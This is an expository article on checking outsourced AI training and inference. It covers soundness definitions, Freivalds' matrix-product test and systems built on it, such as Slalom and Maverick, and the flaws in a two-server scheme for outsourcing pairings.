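# Checking outsourced AI training and inference: when wrong results pass the verification equations

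## What is outsourced and what it means to check it

Verifiable computation is the part of cryptography that deals with checking results computed on someone else's machine. A client sends a function f and an input x to a server, which returns a value y. The client wants good grounds for believing that y = f(x), with less work than computing f(x) again. This goal predates cloud computing. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) takes as its motto a 1991 line about one reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers.

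In AI, the client is usually a developer who rents chips from a cloud company or a user who sends prompts to a company that hosts a model. "Correct" here means only that y is what f produces from x. If a language model makes a false statement about history, the result is still correct if the provider computed it exactly as agreed.

### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To train a model, the provider repeats one step many times. In each step, it runs a batch of text through the model, measures the prediction error (the loss), computes how changing each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights. It then returns the final weights. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the provider runs the model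 on a prompt and returns text one token at a time.

Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of dozens of identical blocks. Each block contains several linear layers, which multiply the numbers representing the text by a matrix of weights. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a thesis on shrinking language models, lists the matrix products each linear layer requires. For a layer with inputs X and weights W, the forward pass computes Y = XWᵀ. Training needs two more products. One multiplies the gradient at the layer's output by X to get the adjustment to the weights, and the other multiplies that gradient by W to get the error passed back to the previous layer. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, linear layers took 51.8% of the training time of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Attention, the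 part of a block that relates tokens to one another, took another 9.6%.

Matrix products' share of running time understates their share of the arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that they made up over 99% of the arithmetic in training BERT, an older and smaller model, but only 61% of the running time, because the chip spent so long moving data. A check on matrix products therefore covers nearly all of the arithmetic, but it can still miss errors in picking the next token from the computed probabilities, which involves no large product. Two of the failures described below arose in that step.

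### Why the client cannot simply redo the work

The obvious check is to replay the computation on trusted equipment and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025), a method for verifying inference, starts from this idea, which is workable for a handful of answers from a model with public weights.

Replaying a whole training run to check it is impractical for a client. GPT-3 took nearly 300 GPU-years on Nvidia's V100 chips, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), so a client with one such chip would need about three centuries to repeat the run. The largest runs now occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Running a finished model takes less computation but can still require substantial hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) cites the official deployment guide for Kimi K2, a large model with public weights, whose smallest recommended installation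 has 16 GPUs. A client that owned such equipment would have little reason to rent. Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues (2016) likewise object to re-execution in general, in *Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification*, because it loses much of the benefit of using a cloud.

Walfish and Blumberg find that each of the less demanding substitutes relies on an awkward assumption. A client can send the same job to several servers and compare the results, but this works only if the servers' failures are uncorrelated, which is doubtful when they all run the same hardware and software. Checking a small sample catches wrong results only if they are fairly frequent. Secure hardware requires the client to trust the hardware. Walfish and Blumberg want a test that starts from a specification of correct behaviour and exposes any departure from it, so that nobody has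 to list in advance the ways a server might fail.

### The standard form

Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno gave the standard formal definition of this aim in 2010. As Buchmann and colleagues restate it, a scheme consists of four algorithms, and the client runs all of them except Compute.

- KeyGen takes the function f and a security parameter λ, a number that sets how hard cheating should be. It produces a secret key and a verification key for the client, and an evaluation key, which encodes f, for the server.
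- ProbGen takes the secret key and an input x. It produces an encoded input for the server and a decoding value that the client keeps.
- Compute takes the evaluation key and the encoded input and produces an encoded result.
- Verify takes the encoded result, the verification key and the decoding value. It outputs either y or the symbol ⊥, which means "reject".

In many simple schemes the core of Verify is a verification equation, an equality that the client tests on the returned values.

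Completeness means that if everyone runs the algorithms as written, Verify outputs f(x) for every x. Soundness concerns servers that deviate from the algorithms. *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* (Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, 2012) defines it through a game. The server receives the public keys and chooses the input x. The client encodes x, and the server can return any response. The server wins if Verify outputs a value that is neither ⊥ nor f(x). The scheme is sound if every server with feasible computing power (formally, polynomial time) wins with negligible probability, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows.

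Parno and colleagues call these two properties correctness and security. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz call them completeness and soundness in *From Secrecy to Soundness* (2010). The second pair of terms is less confusing because it leaves the word "correct" free to describe the result.

The scheme must also be efficient, meaning that ProbGen and Verify together take less computation than f. KeyGen may take a lot of computation, since the client runs it once and spreads that work over many inputs.

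If Verify returns whatever the server sent, the check takes no computation and the scheme is complete, because it accepts every honest result. It also accepts every wrong one. Suppose instead that the client asks for the answer twice and tests whether y₁ = y₂. If f always gives the same output for the same input, an honest server always passes, but so does a server that picks a random number and sends it twice, because the equation doesn't involve f or x. Proving that honest results satisfy an equation proves only completeness, and no number of trial runs with honest servers will reveal that soundness is missing.

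The efficiency requirement makes the problem hard. Any two of completeness, soundness and efficiency are easy to achieve without the third. For example, a client that rejects everything is perfectly sound and efficient but not complete, and a client that recomputes f(x) is complete and sound but not efficient.

Soundness can also hold for one answer and fail for another. Parno and colleagues build their scheme from a check with this property. Suppose f outputs only 0 or 1. The client encrypts a random message so that the server can decrypt it exactly when f(x) = 1. If the server returns the message, f(x) must be 1, apart from the negligible chance of a lucky guess. If it returns nothing, either f(x) = 0 or the server withheld the message, so a client that treats no reply as 0 can be made to accept 0 when f(x) = 1. The scheme therefore adds a second encrypted message for the opposite function.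 An honest server can always decrypt exactly one of the two, and the client rejects if it receives neither.

A proof of soundness depends on what the server can see. In the 2010 form, the client's keys are secret, and Parno and colleagues point to concrete attacks on several schemes of this type in which the server observes, over many runs, which of its answers the client accepted. A client that complains about each rejected result gives the server this information. The public-key version from Parno and colleagues removes the problem because checking an answer no longer involves any long-term secret.

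### Semi-honest and malicious servers

The theorems in much of the literature on private computation assume a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol and returns correct results but may try to learn something from the messages it sees. A malicious server may return anything. Applebaum and colleagues state that their definition of security against semi-honest parties requires neither secrecy nor correctness once a party is malicious.

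A proof about a semi-honest server assumes that the server ran Compute as written. Under that assumption, y = f(x) follows from completeness alone, so the proof mainly has to show that the server learned nothing about x. The same proof would hold if Verify accepted everything, so it cannot be evidence that the check works.

Fully homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The client sends an encryption of x, the server applies f, and the client decrypts f(x). If the server instead applies a function g that takes less computation, the client decrypts g(x), and the decryption doesn't reveal the substitution. *vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) drops the semi-honest assumption because a server might alter the outcome, or invent one without doing the computation.

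### How a returned result can be wrong

We call a returned value malformed if the agreed computation does not produce it. Such values come from hardware faults, software bugs, a provider saving money, and deliberate tampering.

The hardware problem is called silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without signalling an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite Meta's count of six interruptions it caused in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. They obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both, using software that makes healthy machines agree exactly. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values leaving the attention modules in the forward pass were wrong on average,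 while three machines showed no errors in that test. Over a longer stretch of pretraining, the loss stayed similar on both sides while the weights drifted apart, so a normal-looking loss curve is poor evidence that the returned weights are correct. The size of the first error is also a poor guide to its lasting effect. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large deviations fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting damage.

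Software bugs can also produce wrong results that look normal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality to cope with demand, and admitted that its own evaluations had failed to capture what users were reporting. OpenAI (2024) traced a spell of nonsensical answers to programs on its GPUs that produced slightly wrong numbers in certain configurations. The University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026) presents a diagnostic tool and tests it on 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models. With such bugs, the program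 keeps running and returns a well-formed but wrong answer.

A provider can also profit by doing less work than it charges for. The provider in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) may serve the model the client pays for, a degraded version of it, or a cheaper model, and researchers have measured substitution among commercial providers. Degrading a model often means quantizing it, which stores its numbers with fewer bits and so rounds them more coarsely. In *Compression Trinity*, rounding the weights of LLaMA-2-7B from 16 bits to 4 makes them a quarter of the size and lowers average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 54.61% to 53.63%, a drop few users would notice from the answers. Some of these changes are ordinary engineering, though, and *Ventor-QTest* cautions that an outsider who sees only responses cannot tell them from a breach of contract.

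Tampering differs in that somebody wants a particular wrong answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives the example of software agents that trade on a false market signal after an attacker has compromised the service behind them. A check should be designed with the server's motive in mind, because motive limits what the server will spend and how often it will cheat. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing method, assumes a provider that wants to cut costs or inflate bills and that misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. This assumption is reasonable for a company that secretly serves a smaller model, but it excludes an attacker who alters one answer in a million.

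A semi-honest assumption excludes all of these cases, including faults and bugs, because the definition concerns what the server returns, not what its owner intended. A conscientious company with a defective chip has still departed from the protocol. Soundness against a malicious server also covers accidents, because such a server may return anything at all. But a check that catches accidents may not catch deliberate tampering. A checksum whose rule the server knows will catch many accidental errors, but Lou and colleagues note that an attacker can alter the data and the checksum together so that they still match.

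### Correct result, agreed model, private input

People often confuse three claims about an outsourced computation: that the result is correct, that the provider used the agreed model, and that the input stayed private.

Homomorphic encryption keeps the user's data private but does not by itself show that the result is correct. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, assumes the opposite situation, in which the user lets the provider read the prompt but does not trust it to run the agreed model or return the correct output.

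Correctness and model identity are harder to separate. If the client can write f down completely, with its weights, number format and rule for choosing tokens, then y = f(x) already implies that the agreed model computed y. Usually, though, the weights belong to the provider and the client has never seen them, so the provider supplies part of f. It could substitute a small model and run it correctly, and every multiplication would pass a check against the small model's matrices. Closing this gap requires the provider to publish a commitment beforehand, a short value that fixes the weights so that the provider cannot swap them unnoticed. *NanoZK* ties its proofs to such a value. The client still needs some reason to believe that the committed weights are those of the advertised model, since the model name in a provider's interface is only the provider's claim.

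The right model can also give the wrong result. The Claude Sonnet 4 users whose requests went to the wrong servers received degraded answers, although the answers did come from Sonnet 4. Whether a quantized model gives a wrong result depends on what the parties agreed. *IMMACULATE* treats running a model in an 8-bit format as dishonest if the provider advertised a 16-bit one. If the parties never agreed on a number format, there is no single f against which to check the answer.

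## Freivalds' test: a short check that covers the whole answer

A client that outsources a matrix product can check the result by testing an equation that involves both the function and its input, which takes much less arithmetic than computing the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published this test in 1977, and its proof of soundness is only a few lines long. Several current checks on AI providers build on it because matrix products make up nearly all the arithmetic in a language model.

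### The test and its error bound

Suppose the client sends two n × n matrices A and B, and the server returns a matrix C that is supposed to equal AB. The client picks a random vector r, a column of n numbers, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Because of the brackets, the client first multiplies B by r, which gives another column of n numbers, and then multiplies A by that column, so it never computes AB. Computing Cr as well brings the total to three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² multiplications of numbers.

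If C = AB, the two sides agree for every r, so the test is complete. For soundness, let D = AB − C. The test passes exactly when Dr = 0. If C is wrong anywhere, D has at least one nonzero entry, say the one in row j and column k. Entry j of Dr is the sum

Dⱼ₁r₁ + Dⱼ₂r₂ + … + Dⱼₙrₙ.

If we fix every entry of r except rₖ, the sum becomes Dⱼₖrₖ + c for some constant c, which is zero only when rₖ = −c/Dⱼₖ. So for any choice of the other entries, at most one value of rₖ lets the wrong answer pass.

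The error bound depends on how many values the client can choose from for each entry of r. If the client picks each entry as 0 or 1 with equal probability, it picks the bad value at most half the time, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses this argument to prove the bound for 0/1 vectors. If the client instead picks from a whole finite field F with |F| elements, such as the integers modulo a prime, the probability is at most 1/|F|. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) states the general version, in which entries drawn uniformly from any set S inside the field give a bound of 1/|S|.

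Repeating the test k times with fresh vectors lowers the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. With 0/1 vectors, a wrong answer has at most about a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds. A single round modulo a prime near 2³¹ lowers that chance to about one in two billion, which is why practical schemes tend to use large fields rather than many rounds.

### An example modulo 7

Take these matrices, written row by row, with all arithmetic modulo 7:

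- A = [[1,2],[3,4]]
- B = [[2,0],[1,5]]
- true product AB = [[4,3],[3,6]]
- returned product C = [[4,3],[3,5]]

The server has changed one entry from 6 to 5. Suppose the client draws r = (1,2). Then Br = (2,4) and A(Br) = (3,1), but Cr = (3,6). The second entries differ, so the client rejects. If it draws r = (3,0) instead, both sides equal (5,2) and the client accepts the wrong matrix.

The difference D = AB − C is [[0,0],[0,1]], so Dr = (0, r₂), and the wrong product passes only when r₂ = 0. This holds for 7 of the 49 possible vectors, so the chance of passing equals the bound of 1/7. With 0/1 vectors, it holds for 2 of 4, which equals the bound of 1/2, so neither bound can be improved in general.

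A server that gets more of the matrix wrong is usually more likely to be caught. If C were wrong by 1 in both diagonal entries, Dr would be (r₁, r₂), and only r = (0,0) would pass, one vector in 49. In general, with r uniform over the field, the probability of passing is |F| to the power −d, where d is the rank of D (its number of linearly independent rows). If the server returns a large matrix of random numbers, D will almost always have rank close to n, so the server has practically no chance of passing. Errors confined to one entry or one row are the hardest to catch, and the bound of 1/|F| already covers them.

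### What the proof needs

The argument relies on every entry of C entering the equation. In Freivalds' test, each entry in column k is multiplied by rₖ on the right-hand side. If the client always used r = (1,0), Cr would be the first column of C, so the second column could contain anything, and the altered 5 in the example would pass every time. Zeros in a random r do not weaken the test beyond the stated bound, because the server cannot know in advance which columns they will remove.

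Comparing only some entries saves work but can miss an error in the others, as Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) show in *Maverick*, a system for checking language-model inference. Suppose the answer has m entries, and the client picks t of them at random, gives those random nonzero weights, and ignores the rest. If exactly one entry is wrong, the client notices only if that entry is among the t, so the wrong answer passes with probability 1 − t/m. With 16,384 entries and 31 of them tested, that probability is about 99.8%.

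The proof also assumes that D stays constant while r varies. This holds if the client draws r after receiving the answer and the server could not predict r. *Maverick* requires the server to deliver all its outputs before the client draws any challenge. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a project on sampled proofs for inference, likewise applies the error bound only to a fixed incorrect product.

Suppose the server knows beforehand that r will be (1,2). It can return [[4,3],[1,0]], whose entire second row is wrong. Multiplied by r, this matrix gives (3,1), the same as the true product, so the client is certain to accept it. For this r, 48 wrong matrices pass. The 1/7 bound does not apply here because it assumes the server cannot predict r. The same problem arises if the client generates r with a random-number generator whose starting value can be guessed.

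The client may draw r earlier, as long as the answer cannot depend on it. Some schemes save work by drawing a secret once and reusing it for many answers. The server can then learn about the secret from each acceptance or rejection, as in the attacks on secret-key schemes mentioned above.

The answer must also stay unchanged after the test. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a protected module that hands work to an untrusted GPU. One attack it lists is swapping the data after the check but before use. The module freezes the submitted bytes before any challenge exists and later uses exactly those bytes. If it didn't use the same bytes, a sound test could approve one matrix while the computation continued with another.

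The proof also divides by Dⱼₖ, which requires Dⱼₖ to have an inverse. Every nonzero number in a field has one, but this is false in ordinary processor arithmetic, which works modulo 2⁶⁴. If an entry is wrong by 2⁶³, multiplying the error by any even number gives zero, so half of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of rₖ hide it. Xue and colleagues report that the bound for their own check fails in this arithmetic, and they work modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead. With floating-point numbers, honest results match only approximately, so the client has to allow a tolerance.

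### From one test to program checking

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this kind of test into a general theory called program checking. A checker receives a program that is supposed to compute a function f, and one input x. It may also run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it should accept if the program is correct on every input and reject if the program's answer on x is wrong. The checker does not have to certify the whole program, so a program with many bugs may pass on an input where its answer is right.

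This is the situation of a client who wants one correct answer from a machine it cannot inspect. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's work to grow more slowly than the program's running time. Whether a check of a matrix product meets this requirement depends on how much harder it is to multiply matrices than to check the product.

### The gap between checking and computing

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. One round of Freivalds' test takes about 3n², fewer by a factor of n/3. For n = 16,384, that factor is more than 5,000.

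However, some multiplication methods need fewer operations. Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 later methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest exponent that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. If so, the advantage of checking over computing would grow more slowly than any fixed power of n.

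In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how the result came in two halves, starting with the faster method at the start of October. Several mathematicians then proved that half again in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other researchers. The November paper supplies the lower bound, and OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean. The proof of the lower bound is by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could compress a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different, further than a separate theorem allows.

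The faster method narrows the known gap between computing and checking from a factor of about n^0.37 to about n^0.25, but the lower bound proves that no algorithm of this algebraic kind can close it. Freivalds' test therefore satisfies Blum and Kannan's rule for every such program.

The guaranteed gap is small at realistic sizes, though. According to Maier, the theorem proves that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. This exceeds the 3n² multiplications of one test only for n above 1,296, and at n = 16,384 it is not quite twice as large. The practical advantage of checking is far larger because the algorithms that working systems run are far from the theoretical optimum. Maier expects the theorem to change nothing in practical computing, since it concerns how operation counts grow, not running times on actual chips.

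Freivalds' test takes longer in practice than operation counts suggest. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), a proposal for specifying what GPU routines must compute, reports timings for ten rounds of the test on three chips. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten rounds. The table compares Veit's measurements for 32-bit numbers with the share expected from counting multiplications alone.

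| Matrix size n | Expected from counting | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
| 4,096 | 0.73% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.18% | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.09% | not measured | 0.59% | 0.48% |

At n = 1,024, checking on either server chip takes longer than multiplying. These chips run at full speed only when they can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory, as in multiplying two large square matrices. Multiplying a matrix by a vector allows almost no reuse. Veit therefore places the ten random vectors side by side in one thin matrix, so the chip does three multiplications by a thin matrix instead of thirty by a vector. The arithmetic is the same, but without this step checking on the H100 takes 1,312% of the multiplication time at n = 1,024 and still 3.2% at the largest size.

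Training usually runs in a 16-bit format, which raises the overhead at the largest size to 2.69% on the H100 and 1.55% on the MI300X, because the chips' special circuits speed up the square multiplication more than the thin ones. This overhead is still small for a client with large matrices, but a client with small matrices should compute the product directly.

### Slalom: fixed weights and a secret vector

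Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* applied the test to neural networks in 2018. The client is an enclave, a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Enclaves were slow at the time, so *Slalom* sends each linear layer to a fast GPU in the same machine and treats the GPU as the untrusted server. The enclave tests the returned product, applies the layer's nonlinear function itself and uses the result as the next layer's input. On VGG16, an image-recognition network, the nonlinear functions made up only about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread.

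Because the weights W don't change during inference, the enclave in *Slalom* can draw a secret vector s once and compute Ws in advance. When the GPU returns y as the product of an input x and W, the enclave compares y·s with x·(Ws). Each side is a dot product, so the check takes about one multiplication for each number in the input and output.

To get exact arithmetic, Tramèr and Boneh round weights and inputs to integers modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. With two rounds of the test per layer and about a million possible values for each random entry, a wrong result from the GPU has less than one chance in 22 billion of passing the checks on a 50-layer network. The system processed between 6 and 20 times as many images as an enclave alone on most of the networks they tried, with smaller gains on MobileNet, a network designed to use little computation.

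Reusing s weakens the guarantee slowly. Tramèr and Boneh show that the chance of error grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. Merbaum and colleagues consider this a drawback because repeated queries leak the secret, which eventually has to be replaced.

Training was left to later work. Freivalds' test applies in principle, because training uses the same kinds of products, but every training step changes the weights and makes the stored product Ws obsolete. Rounding to integers is also harder because the weights change so much in size during a run.

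### Maverick: one token at a time

Freivalds' test saves the client no work when a language model generates a token, unlike when an image network processes a large batch. To generate a token, the provider multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector, so the client has to check that y = Mx, where M is an m × n matrix. The test compares (rᵀM)x with rᵀy, where rᵀ is r written as a row. Computing rᵀM takes mn multiplications, as many as computing Mx itself.

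*Slalom* avoids this work with its secret, precomputed product. Merbaum and colleagues wanted a check that has no secret to leak and that anyone could prepare once for all users of a public model. They start from the quick test that looks at only t entries, which misses an isolated error 99.8% of the time in the example above. They improve it with an error-correcting code, a fixed rule that turns a list of m numbers into a longer, redundant list of N numbers. With a good code, any two different lists differ in a large fraction of places after encoding. A single wrong entry in y therefore changes, say, half of the encoded answer, so a random sample of the encoded entries is likely to catch the error.

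The procedure has these steps:

1. Before any queries, someone encodes the columns of M and publishes the result, a matrix Q. Both the code and M are public, so anyone can recompute Q.
2. The server returns y, and the client encodes it, which takes time proportional to its length.
3. The client picks t random positions and a random nonzero weight for each.
4. It combines the chosen rows of Q with those weights, multiplies the combination by x, and compares the result with the same weighted combination of the encoded y.

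If a wrong answer differs from the right one in at least a fraction δ of positions after encoding, all t chosen positions miss the error with probability at most (1−δ)ᵗ. If at least one hits it, the random weights cancel the error with probability at most 1/(|F|−1). A wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most (1−δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F|−1), however much computing power the server has. *Maverick* uses δ = 1/2, t = 31, a field of about two billion elements and two rounds, which brings the bound below one in a trillion. The code is also drawn at random, so the full bound must add the small probability of drawing a bad one.

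On one processor thread, checking a product with a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix took 3.95 milliseconds, while computing it took 135 milliseconds. With 256 × 256 matrices, checking was slower than computing the product. Preparing the large matrix was a one-time step that took more than two minutes, and the prepared data take up a lot of space. At the code rate in this benchmark, Q has eight times as many rows as M, and Merbaum and colleagues call the client's storage a main bottleneck of their approach.

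The client can also wait and check many tokens together. For each weight matrix, it multiplies each input vector and its returned output by the same fresh secret random number, then sums the scaled inputs and the scaled outputs separately. It then checks only whether the matrix times the first sum equals the second. This is Freivalds' test with the input vectors as the columns of B and the secret numbers as r. If any returned output was wrong, the check fails except with probability 1/|F|.

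Checking each product separately would not verify a whole answer, because a server could compute a correct product from the wrong input. *Maverick*'s client therefore computes every input itself. If the user doesn't need to hide the prompt, the server runs the whole model and streams the output of every matrix product, 257 per token for Qwen3-32B. The client recomputes all the steps between these products and checks that each returned token is the one the model scored highest.

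The replay must match the server's results bit for bit, so Merbaum and colleagues built it only from basic operations that all standard processors round identically. They also round weights and inputs to integers for the matrix products, so the client verifies a slightly altered model. On a standard text sample, prediction quality changed by at most 0.04% for the Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4.

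An ordinary laptop and a desktop with a modest graphics card generated tokens from Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster this way than when running the model themselves. They could also use Llama 4, with 400 billion weights, which neither could run on its own. The drawback is network traffic. The desktop received 13.8 megabytes per token for Qwen3-32B, or 7.1 if it did part of the multiplication on its own card.

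Freivalds' test requires public weights. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights cannot multiply them by a random vector. The auditor needs the weights themselves, some authenticated way of opening them, or another kind of proof.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also starts from public weights but reduces what the client must store. The client uses two servers, each of which may be malicious, and checks the result with information that the model's owner posts alongside the weights. The prompt stays hidden from both servers. For Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 megabytes of local storage, compared with 140 gigabytes for running the model.

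In exchange, the client has to assume that the two servers do not collude. Merbaum and colleagues add that whoever prepares the posted information must not collude with the server doing the computation. They also note that the soundness proof covers only servers with limited computing power. *Maverick* needs neither assumption about collusion, and its check holds even against servers with unlimited computing power, but its client must store much more.

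### 2G2T: a secret that even an unlimited server cannot find

A client that keeps one secret for many checks can still have a complete proof. Khabbazian (2026), in *2G2T*, gives a clear example from outside AI. The outsourced task is a sum that takes up much of the work in verifying certain cryptographic proofs. It takes place in a group with q elements, where q is a prime. One can think of the elements as points that can be added together, so that multiplying a point by 5 means adding up five copies of it. Given public points P₁, …, Pₙ and numbers x₁, …, xₙ, the client wants

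A* = x₁P₁ + … + xₙPₙ.

During a one-time setup, the client chooses a secret number r and secret numbers ρ₁, …, ρₙ. It publishes the points Tᵢ = rPᵢ + ρᵢQ, where Q is another public point. For each query, the server returns A, which should equal A*, and B, which should equal B* = x₁T₁ + … + xₙTₙ. The client computes s = x₁ρ₁ + … + xₙρₙ with ordinary arithmetic modulo q and accepts if

B = rA + sQ.

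An honest server always passes, because adding up the definitions of the Tᵢ gives B* = rA* + sQ. Subtracting this from the client's equation shows what a dishonest one needs:

B − B* = r(A − A*).

If A is wrong, A − A* is not zero, and only one value of r can satisfy the equation. The server can choose any A and B, but submitting a wrong pair amounts to guessing r once.

The published points don't help with that guess, even with unlimited computing power. For every possible value of r, exactly one choice of the ρᵢ would have produced the same Tᵢ, so all q values remain equally likely. A wrong A passes with probability at most 1/q, about 2⁻²⁵² in the group Khabbazian tested. Checking was up to about 300 times faster than computing the sum, but the server had to compute two sums instead of one.

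Khabbazian's proof also covers a server that learns whether the client accepted each earlier answer and adjusts its later answers accordingly. A rejected wrong answer rules out only the one value of r that would have made it pass. After e attempts, the server's total chance of success is at most e/q, so the client can reuse its secret for any realistic number of queries.

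## A two-server scheme whose equations leave the real answer unchecked

Freivalds' test and *2G2T* put the returned answer itself into the equation, so a wrong answer passes only if the server guesses a number it cannot see. In some schemes for outsourcing cryptographic work, the client instead mixes in test queries whose answers it already knows, and trusts the real answers if the server gets the test queries right. Every equation in such a scheme can hold even when the real answer is wrong.

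A 2015 scheme for outsourcing bilinear pairings, a computationally heavy operation in modern cryptography, works this way. A note from the same year argues that its check fails. The note is right about the equations but omits the feature that makes the test queries useful. The 2015 paper also claimed no more than an even chance of catching a cheating server.

### Two untrusted programs

The model behind the scheme goes back to Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya's 2005 paper, *How To Securely Outsource Cryptographic Computations*. They wanted devices as weak as radio tags, which have no power source of their own, to use public-key cryptography with the help of software that might be malicious. Such software can fail "intelligently", choosing when to fail based on what it has learned about the input. For example, it might encrypt badly whenever it recognises a competitor's public key. It can also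 fail for reasons unrelated to the input, such as a bug that spoils every thousandth call.

Disguising the inputs deals with intelligent failures, because the helper can no longer use the inputs to choose when to fail. The helper can still fail at random, so the client also needs a way to detect bad software. Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya measure this with β-checkability. A scheme is β-checkable if, for every input, whenever the helper deviates from its advertised function during the run, the client detects it with probability at least β. A deviating helper therefore escapes detection with probability at most 1 − β. The usual definition of soundness requires the probability of escape to be negligible.

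Their own scheme outsources modular exponentiation (raising a number to a large power modulo a prime) to two programs. The two-untrusted-program model allows an adversary to write both programs and give them a joint strategy in advance. Once the client has installed them, the adversary and the programs can exchange messages only through the client. The "one-malicious" version also assumes that at most one program deviates on more than a negligible fraction of inputs, as if the client had bought the same software from two vendors, at least one of them honest. The client doesn't know which program might deviate.

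The scheme has β = 1/2. An earlier method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld guaranteed a correct output every time, but it needed four programs and more computation. Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya accepted the lower figure to reduce the client's work, arguing that software which often fails on random inputs "will not be on the market long". Their check is meant to expose a bad vendor over many uses, not to certify a particular answer.

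They also give higher chances of detection for tasks that use several exponentiations: 7/8 for a form of encryption that needs three, and 3/4 for a signature check that needs two. Those figures assume the program misbehaves on every exponentiation, because they are calculated by multiplying the chances of escaping detection on each one. A program that spoils only one of the three still escapes half the time.

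### What a pairing does

A bilinear pairing e takes a point from one group and a point from another and returns an element of a third group, called the target group. All three groups have the same prime number q of elements. As in *2G2T*, one can add points together and multiply a point by a number. The defining property of a pairing is that multipliers on the points come out as exponents:

e(xR, yQ) = e(R, Q)ˣʸ.

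This lets someone test a relation between secret multipliers without knowing them. In one widely used signature scheme, the signer has a secret number s and a public key sQ. The signature on a message is sH, where H is a point computed from the message. Anyone can check the signature by testing whether e(sH, Q) = e(H, sQ), since both sides equal e(H, Q)ˢ.

Pairings are slow, however. Pérez Keilty (2026), in *Delegating Bilinear Pairings*, measured about 3.2 million processor cycles for a pairing on one standard curve and 0.37 million for multiplying a point in the first group by a number. A smart card or a hardware wallet (a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys) may be unable to compute a pairing at all.

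Labels make the algebra easier to follow. Every point in the first group is a multiple of a fixed point P₁, and every point in the second is a multiple of a fixed point P₂, so we can label each point with its multiplier. Each target element is a power of e(P₁, P₂), so we label it with its exponent. Pairing the points labelled 3 and 5 then gives the element labelled 15. Multiplying two target elements adds their labels, and inverting an element changes the sign of its label, all modulo q. Nobody can feasibly compute these labels in the groups that cryptographers use, but they let us check a formula by hand.

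### The scheme step by step

*Efficient algorithms for secure outsourcing of bilinear pairings* (Chen, Susilo and colleagues, 2015) presents a scheme designed to let a client obtain the pairing e(A, B) while hiding A, B and the result from both servers. Beforehand, a trusted machine loads a table into the client's memory. Each entry contains two random points V₁ and V₂, the multiples v₁V₁, v₂V₁ and v₂V₂ for random numbers v₁ and v₂, and the computed pairing e(v₁V₁, v₂V₂).

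Each run uses three fresh entries. One disguises A and B. The other two, built on points X and Y, supply the test queries.

1. The client sends the first server, U₁, four pairs of points in random order. Two are real queries, with the correct answers α₁ = e(A + v₁V₁, B + v₂V₂) and δ = e(v₁V₁ + v₂V₁, V₂). Two are test queries, (x₁X₁, x₂X₂) and (y₁Y₁, y₂Y₂).
2. The client sends the second server, U₂, four pairs, again in random order. The real queries have the answers α₂ = e(A + V₁, v₂V₂) and α₃ = e(v₁V₁, B + V₂). The test queries are the same two pairs that U₁ received.
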